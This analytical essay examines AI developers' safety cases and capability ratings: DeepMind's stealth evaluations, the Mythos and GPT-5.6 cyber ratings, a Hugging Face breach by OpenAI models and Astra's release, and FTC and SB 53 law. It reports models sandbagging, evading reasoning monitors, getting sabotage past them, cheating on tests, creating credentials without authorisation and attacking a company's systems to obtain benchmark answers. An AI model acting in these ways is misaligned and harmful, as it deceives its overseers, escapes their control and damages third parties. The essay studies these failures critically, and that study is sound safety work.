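The reviewers judged that two of the five stealth challenges provide meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past a monitoring program. A model could fail the customer support challenge because it plans badly, even if it were good at hiding. Gemini did about as well as people on the other two challenges, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

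Nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges require the model to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. The challenges also measure what the model does, so a model that understood its situation but gave up easily would fail them. Most last for a single session, while a deployed agent might learn about its surroundings over many sessions. These are all doubts about construct validity, and more attempts at the same challenges would not remove them.

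The two reviewers who weighed the evidence admitted that the outputs of the exercise "were not directly useful". They found that the probabilities they needed were highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped, but they still valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles. Their experience suggests a limit to the calculations testers can make from clean red-team results. A tester can calculate the chance of getting 520 harmless answers at a given harm rate, but nobody knows the chance that a stealthy model would fail a customer support game.

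DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have sandbagged, which would make its scores only a lower bound on its abilities. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not proved that the model didn't sandbag. If Mahran's theorem about hidden abilities applies to real models, behavioural tests could never prove this, so the reviewers' demand is too strong. Their fairer criticism is that DeepMind had not tried to draw out hidden abilities or looked for them in the model's internal workings.

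The reviewers are just as demanding about the overall standard. They say engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No AI developer could do that, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. They advise adding other kinds of evidence, such as how the company controls changes to a model, protects its testing software from interference and trains its safety staff.

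### What publication achieved

The reviewers could criticise individual steps only because DeepMind had published them. They called the case "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and commended DeepMind for making its tests public. DeepMind had already pointed out ten of the 20 defeaters they listed. A company that published only a score and a verdict would have received far fewer objections, but readers would have learned less.

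The review took about four months of one person's work, which is little by the standards of AI development. The reviewers had already noted many of the problems as doubts on first reading. They say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. Phuong clarified the headline claim for them before they started. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft but does not appear to have published a reply.

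Other organisations could also build on a public safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They use DeepMind's case as a component of the company's own safety case. They argue that real customers would benefit from such components but that developers do not currently provide them. They also warn that AI can now write a coherent safety case, so having one no longer shows that anybody at the company understands the risks.

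### From research paper to release decisions

The reviewers assessed the case as if it were meant to support a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. If it was only a research exercise, their standard was too strict. The evidence on how DeepMind used the case is mixed. Google used the test results in its model card to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its capability thresholds for deceptive alignment. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published four months later, described the thresholds for this kind of risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

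In November 2025 Google relied on the argument more directly when it released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google said this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Because Google used the argument to discount a warning sign in a model it was releasing, the argument should be held to the standard of a release decision.

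The same report describes some improvements. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging and inspected transcripts by hand. It found no sandbagging, though in some transcripts Gemini 3 Pro indicated that its environment was artificial.

Google then lowered its classification of these abilities in a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The new version appeared on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it was not a response to the published criticism. The description of stealth and situational awareness that used to define a "critical" level, for risks of severe harm, now defines a "tracked" level, for risks of significant but not severe harm. Google requires a safety case only at critical levels, so a model that reached the tracked level would get periodic risk assessments instead. However, the new level has explicit criteria for accepting the risk, which the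 old one lacked.

The new framework partly addresses the complaint about undefined deployments by naming high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure and automating AI research. It still gives no figure for severe harm. It also allows Google to accept a model at the tracked level if the company judges it very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That judgment would bring back the question about the model's goals, which the 2025 argument avoided.

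Google may need such an argument soon. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 commentary on the model of that name, that Google's safety assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Its evaluation awareness was much higher than before. Argon could often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, although this hurt its performance on hard tasks.

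## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: cyber ratings compared with later evidence

Outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's safety rating, whether it is high or low. A company gets publicity by calling its model dangerously capable, and it avoids costly safeguards by rating the model below a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. In July OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 models fell short of "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its safety framework, and critics soon suspected it of understating the models' abilities. Later evidence supports Anthropic on one of the two skills it claimed for its model. It weakens OpenAI's case for its rating but doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

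### Mythos Preview and the suspicion of hype

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic claimed "a leap" in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw.

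The restriction made misuse harder, but it also kept most outsiders from checking the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that it was unclear how much people had helped the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was "50/50" on the question, although critics had accused him of being too alarmist about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, which did get access, called the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

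Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on both skills. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a score predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people considered its equal, was about three months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months).

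Epoch also explained why people had seen so little difference between the two models. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The gap appeared on harder tests. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the stronger version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The argument that GPT-5.5's uneventful launch proved the alarm false therefore fails, because that launch didn't test a model as strong as the one Anthropic's partners had.

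Epoch relied on scores that others had published, some of them Anthropic's own, and had to adjust a few. For example, many of the flaws in a benchmark called ExploitGym can't be turned into a working attack, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. It found that any ceiling from 50% upwards gave similar results. Several independent testers contributed scores, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's word for the jump in exploit writing.

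Finding flaws was harder to assess because no public benchmark of that skill was still difficult enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead looked at serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have produced a surge with that much extra searching. Testing both models on the same code with the same budget would settle this, but nobody ran that comparison.

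The software library curl came closest to providing a comparison with earlier AI tools, since its maintainers had already used some to search the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that such a heavily audited library had few flaws left to find.

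Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The claimed leap is therefore well supported for exploiting vulnerabilities but unproven for finding them. Whether the model was too dangerous to release also depends on how fast defenders can repair their software. Epoch thought that wide access would probably force them to repair it much faster.

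### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI abilities that could create new risks of severe harm. It has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them "of all severity levels".
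- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

To rate a model below Critical, OpenAI has to rule out both.

The main evidence came from VulnLMP, an internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol looked for flaws in widely used and well-protected software, including web browsers, with access to the source code and enough computing power to follow many leads for days. OpenAI reported that it was "unable to produce functional critical severity exploits in any of the tested software projects". OpenAI added "in standard configurations", which probably refers to the software's settings and leaves open whether Sol succeeded against unusual ones.

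Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control over what the program did, including through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use to crash the program. But Sol never turned a flaw into a complete attack. According to OpenAI, this was mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

Sol's failure on this demanding test supports the rating less than it might seem to. OpenAI did not say how many programs or runs the result covered, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Sol's success rate. OpenAI also described its capability results as a lower bound that longer runs, further training or better software around the model might raise. VulnLMP mainly addresses the first condition, and a model that can't break a browser might still get into a company's network by combining several lesser weaknesses.

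OpenAI's system card also includes outside tests of complete attacks. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It never completed a 23-step attack on a better-protected network, though it reached step 21 three times. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had initial access. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, in some cases with zero-days in widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine failures in nine tries rule out only success rates above about 28%.

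All this was good evidence that Sol had not displayed Critical ability, and weaker evidence that it lacked it.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. A week later Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them internally on ExploitGym, and they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both with refusals weakened so that they would attempt the hacking tasks. OpenAI did not say how much each had contributed, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) only that a combination of models was involved.

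Critics soon compared the breach with the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question but promised a technical report.

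Johnson also identified a possible defence for OpenAI. The first condition requires exploits of all severity levels, and the breach may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. An earlier dispute about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was also about the framework's wording. But this defence doesn't cover the second condition, which has no severity requirement. That condition describes a new attack that a model plans and completes in pursuit of a general goal, which is close to what happened in July. OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not a well-protected target in the relevant sense.

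The critics were judging whichever model had done most of the work, but in July outsiders could not tell which model that was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, identified it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the model was trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and only a few staff used it. Sol had a smaller part, in which its agents reproduced an exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

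The incident is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 than the first reports suggested. With its refusals weakened, Sol used an exploit against a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked it to attack the company. That fits Sol's record of cheating in METR's tests. But reproducing an exploit is much easier than discovering one. If the research model discovered the exploit, the breach was about as likely whether Sol was above or below the threshold, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

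The weakened refusals do not justify the rating, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without its safeguards. They matter more to customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests indicated the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident.

The research model's abilities cast more doubt on the rating than Sol's own conduct does. If a model of similar size became this capable through different training, then Sol's failure in VulnLMP is poor evidence of what Sol could do with more training. In safety-case terms, this is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence for the rating without showing that the rating was wrong. Critics who said that some OpenAI model had crossed the Critical threshold may also have been right. OpenAI evidently never gave the research model that rating, since it called a later model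 the first it had designated Critical.

### What one incident can establish

A single incident can refute a claim that AI systems cannot do something. Since the July incident, developers can no longer argue that a model would break into another company only if a person directed it.

Claims about how often something happens are harder to test this way. Suppose a developer says that its agents attempt an intrusion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs. A single intrusion in 100 runs would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would have at most a 1% chance of happening if the claim were true. If there had been a million runs, one intrusion would be a rate far below the developer's limit. Even when the number of runs is known exactly, a single event gives a 95% interval for the true rate that runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. The agents also worked together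 in July, so it isn't clear whether to count one event or many.

Undetected incidents make the rate still less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the research model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Airlines can calculate meaningful accident rates because they log every flight and nobody overlooks a crash, but a developer that doesn't monitor its models can't conclude much from a month with no known incidents.

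OpenAI had to build a test to measure how often a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. It added decoys, known as honeypots, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests. This is better evidence of Sol's tendencies than the breach was, but it doesn't measure Sol's skill, so it doesn't help settle the question of the Critical rating.

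### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. The classification was precautionary, like those for biological risk. OpenAI had taken GPT-5.6's failure in a hard test as enough to rule out Critical ability in that model. Astra's early results were too strong to rule it out, and the remaining uncertainty was enough to require safeguards.

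Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue under monitoring. In the framework passage Nolan quotes, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so it did not clearly break this promise. Still, the partial pause would have disappointed anyone who expected a complete stop.

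OpenAI had already stopped some training because of the breach. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI stressed that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from Astra's family created an administrator credential without authorisation during a separate test.

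By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most persuasive evidence, which came from tests where human experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them to run commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

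The benchmark scores were less reliable evidence than these working exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is built from known flaws in a browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one from 2024. OpenAI therefore made a new version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did far better than Sol and used two zero-days.

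Irregular's results leave some room to dispute the stricter rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter rating despite these doubts and accepted delays as a result, so publicity was probably not its main motive.

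People could have learned more about GPT-5.6 from the same tests. OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the test behind Sol's rating, and reported no attempt by Sol under the new expert-supervised conditions, in which Astra could direct up to 64 helper agents. Another failure by Sol would have given the July rating much more support, while a success would have shown that it was wrong. Sol's success rate on Irregular's challenges rose from 10% in the July system card to 15% in the September one, but the number of challenges had changed, so the increase may not reflect better elicitation.

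### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company had to show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but no longer had to show that the model lacked a dangerous ability. It therefore needed evidence about both the danger that people might misuse the model and the danger that the model might attack something on its own initiative.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 36%. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, including automated filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber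 work.

On the second danger, Astra never pursued the decoys in the honeypot tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

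OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and puts less incriminating material in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

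Even so, they make the good results harder to interpret. If the monitors depend on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning could be flagged less often while misbehaving just as much. METR had raised a similar worry about Sol's successors. This objection applies less to the honeypot result, because testers can see whether a model tries to reach a decoy, but a model that recognises the decoy may leave it alone.

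### Rewriting the framework

On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also introducing safeguards earlier in development. The Next Web reports that outside organisations would help with the revision, and points out that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI still used the old definition of Critical when it rated Astra in September, so words such as "many" and "hardened" were as open to dispute as they had been in July.

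By November OpenAI had changed how it applied its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review each time a model advances, from research to employee use and then to public release. The company had begun to require safety cases, and it said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It also thought developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

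These changes cover unreleased models, which a better definition of Critical would not have done by itself. The July research model was never a candidate for release, so a rating published at launch would not have covered it. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the company must monitor any model at least as capable as Sol whenever it trains the model by reinforcement learning or tests it with tools, whether or not it plans to release the model.

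## Workado and GPT-5.3-Codex: AI claims under consumer and safety law

OpenAI writes its own cyber thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can revise them later. The law puts some limits on AI companies' claims about their own models. American consumer law requires companies to have evidence for what they tell customers, and regulators applied its standard of proof in 2025 to Workado, a small company selling an AI detector. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. SB 53 has no standard of proof, which became a problem when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the statute.

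### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. In its announcement, the FTC said independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court examined the figure.

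According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the tool's developers had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify only academic writing accurately, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Even a real 98% score on student essays would not have supported a claim about all kinds of text.

The head of the FTC's consumer bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on what the 53% measures. The announcement presents it as accuracy on general content, but the analysis applies it only to AI-written text. If the detector caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, it would be right 74% of the time on an even mix, and a flag would multiply the odds that AI wrote the text by about 11. If it wrongly flagged 53% of human texts as well, a flag would not help tell the two apart. The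 FTC gave no error rate for human texts in either document. But Workado's claim fails on both readings, because a detector that misses 47% of AI texts can't be more than 76.5% accurate on an even mix, even if it never flags human writing.

### Evidence before the claim

Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has held that a company breaks the law if it makes an objective claim about a product without already having a reasonable basis for it. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove that the claim is false. Even if Workado's detector had been 98% accurate, the company would still have broken the rule by advertising that number before it had the evidence.

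In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC listed the factors it considers in deciding how much evidence is reasonable: the kind of product and claim, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. Kaur's formula for a release threshold puts numbers on a similar weighing of errors. An advertiser who mentions a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have at least that level.

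The FTC's *Decision and Order*, in the version proposed for settlement, applies this rule to Workado for 20 years. Whenever the company makes a claim about how well a product detects AI content, it must have "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. Where professionals in the field would expect scientific evidence, Workado must have that. The order defines scientific evidence as tests, analyses, research or studies that meet two conditions:

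- they "have been conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons"
- they are "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results"

The first condition concerns how testers carry out a test, and the second concerns whether the profession accepts the method, similar to the *Frye* rule for expert evidence in court. Workado has to satisfy both, so neither a careful test by an unproven method nor a careless run of a respected benchmark would be enough.

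The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence. Workado therefore can't cite a favourable test and ignore unfavourable ones. Timeliness matters for AI detectors because each new language model may write differently. A detector that recognised GPT-4's prose in 2023 may miss a later model's, so an accurate advertisement can become unsupported while it is running.

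Workado must also keep detailed records, including its reasons for choosing a test method, the test data and their sources, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses. It must keep its statistical analyses too, including confusion matrices (tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer). Many AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities omit such details.

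Workado must keep these records but doesn't have to publish them. In its analysis, the FTC described a further duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order refers to such a provision but doesn't contain it, and the FTC did not list the duty when it announced its final approval. Without that duty, customers would have to rely on the FTC to check the evidence. Each violation of the final order can cost Workado up to $53,088.

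### When the profession has not agreed on a method

Requiring general acceptance is workable where a profession has settled methods, as medicine has for drug trials. AI evaluators still disagree about how much effort to put into elicitation, how to score a model that cheats, and what a score implies about real danger. A strict reading of the FTC's definition might therefore exclude every claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

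An advertiser can tolerate that outcome. A company that can't prove its detector is 98% accurate can say nothing, or claim only that the detector correctly classified 98% of a particular sample of student essays. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model even if no accepted test exists. If the law stopped it from publishing results from unsettled methods, outsiders would know less about the decision.

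A more useful reading is that the profession has to accept the basic practices behind a test, even if it hasn't agreed on the best test. Specialists who prefer different benchmarks still agree that test data should be separate from training data and should resemble the cases the product will be used for. The records listed in the order mostly cover such practices. Workado's alleged failure was in these basic practices, and no reasonable choice of method would have closed the gap between 53% and 98%.

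The condition helps less in a close case. Suppose a detector scores 98% on one mix of texts and 94% on another, and specialists disagree about which mix is more realistic. Whether the advertised figure is supported then depends on whose opinion counts as the profession's. Since most people able to test the strongest AI models work for the companies that build them, the profession's acceptance of a method might show only that the industry finds it convenient.

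Specialists can also keep accepting a method after it stops being useful. A regulator that asked only whether they accepted METR's time horizons could have approved estimates that METR itself considered too long to be reliable.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's results on three hacking tests. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. One test used contest problems for professionals. In another, the model found and exploited flaws in web applications 90% of the time. In the third, it successfully attacked simulated networks in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI counted a scenario as a success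 if the model completed it at least once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI regarded good results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High ability, since the simulated networks had fewer defences and distractions than real ones. Irregular also gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so the rating was precautionary. Critics objected to what OpenAI did after the rating, not to the rating itself.

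OpenAI's framework contains safeguards against outsiders misusing a High model, and OpenAI put these in place. It also contains safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities while the company uses it internally. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

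OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cyber model needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version.

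Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's case, that Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler agreed. OpenAI had published its clarification with the model, not before it, so the clarification looked like an excuse even if it was sincere.

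The wording mattered because OpenAI could not easily argue that it had met the stricter requirement anyway. It monitored employees' use of its coding models only after the fact, and it said this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would have to show.

### Two burdens of proof in one system card

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the rule-out claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust tests nor a threshold for this ability. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgment.

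OpenAI had therefore placed the burden of proof differently for two abilities of the same model. It treated the model as having High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy well either. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the model would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading of the framework.

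OpenAI could reply that it was cautious about hacking because the model had passed three specific tests. Without some trigger like this, a precautionary rule would apply to every model, however weak. The need for a trigger is a good reason to want a test for autonomy, but it does little to justify treating a model as lacking autonomy before such a test exists.

The other evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception, but also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". OpenAI's safety argument about autonomy relied mainly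 on the model's inability, and Apollo warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken arguments of this kind.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, the Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, since the models had reportedly operated independently for days. OpenAI could therefore hardly use the same defence again for the models involved, but the breach doesn't settle the February dispute, because GPT-5.3-Codex was not among the models OpenAI named.

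### What SB 53 makes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has reached them. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the evidence must be.

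The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can therefore set its most important thresholds for much larger disasters than those the law is meant to prevent.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and describe any outside involvement. These reports give readers something to criticise, as OpenAI's system card did. But a company could comply by honestly describing a weak test, unless it had promised a better one in its framework.

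SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The advertising rule is stricter, because an advertiser without adequate evidence loses even if it was sincere. If California challenged OpenAI's statement that it had complied, OpenAI could point to its proxy tests and its experts' opinions as signs of good faith. But the exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse OpenAI for failing to apply a safeguard that its framework required.

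A court hearing the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would therefore start with the meaning of OpenAI's text, not with how dangerous the model was. Judges in contract cases often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The same approach would make sense here, because otherwise a company could write a vague promise and choose whichever meaning suited it after a release.

However, strict interpretation makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Gallagher reports that Anthropic kept its more detailed policy voluntary and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. That framework sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI made an unusually exact promise not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored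 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A judge could enforce a promise as exact as xAI's much more easily than OpenAI's clause, so companies have a reason not to make one.

Supporters of SB 53 regard its lack of fixed standards as deliberate. An analysis for the California Assembly described an earlier draft as a "light-touch approach" centred on transparency. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

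This is a reasonable way to regulate a technology whose tests become obsolete within months. A legislature that had written OpenAI's 2025 hacking benchmarks into law would now be enforcing tests that the best models pass easily. But the plan needs somebody to check the claims, and the Carnegie report says California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. In February, no independent body could decide before the release whether OpenAI had interpreted its framework correctly or whether the model lacked autonomy.

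### What California has done since

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under it. When Nolan asked about the allegation in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and he then sent the company a subpoena. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reports that the FTC, which pursued Workado, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into possible dangers to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

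California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not under SB 53. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, although it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project made a similar accusation, but the state is using consumer law. If the claim succeeds, other developers will have to treat reassurances about testing more like advertising.

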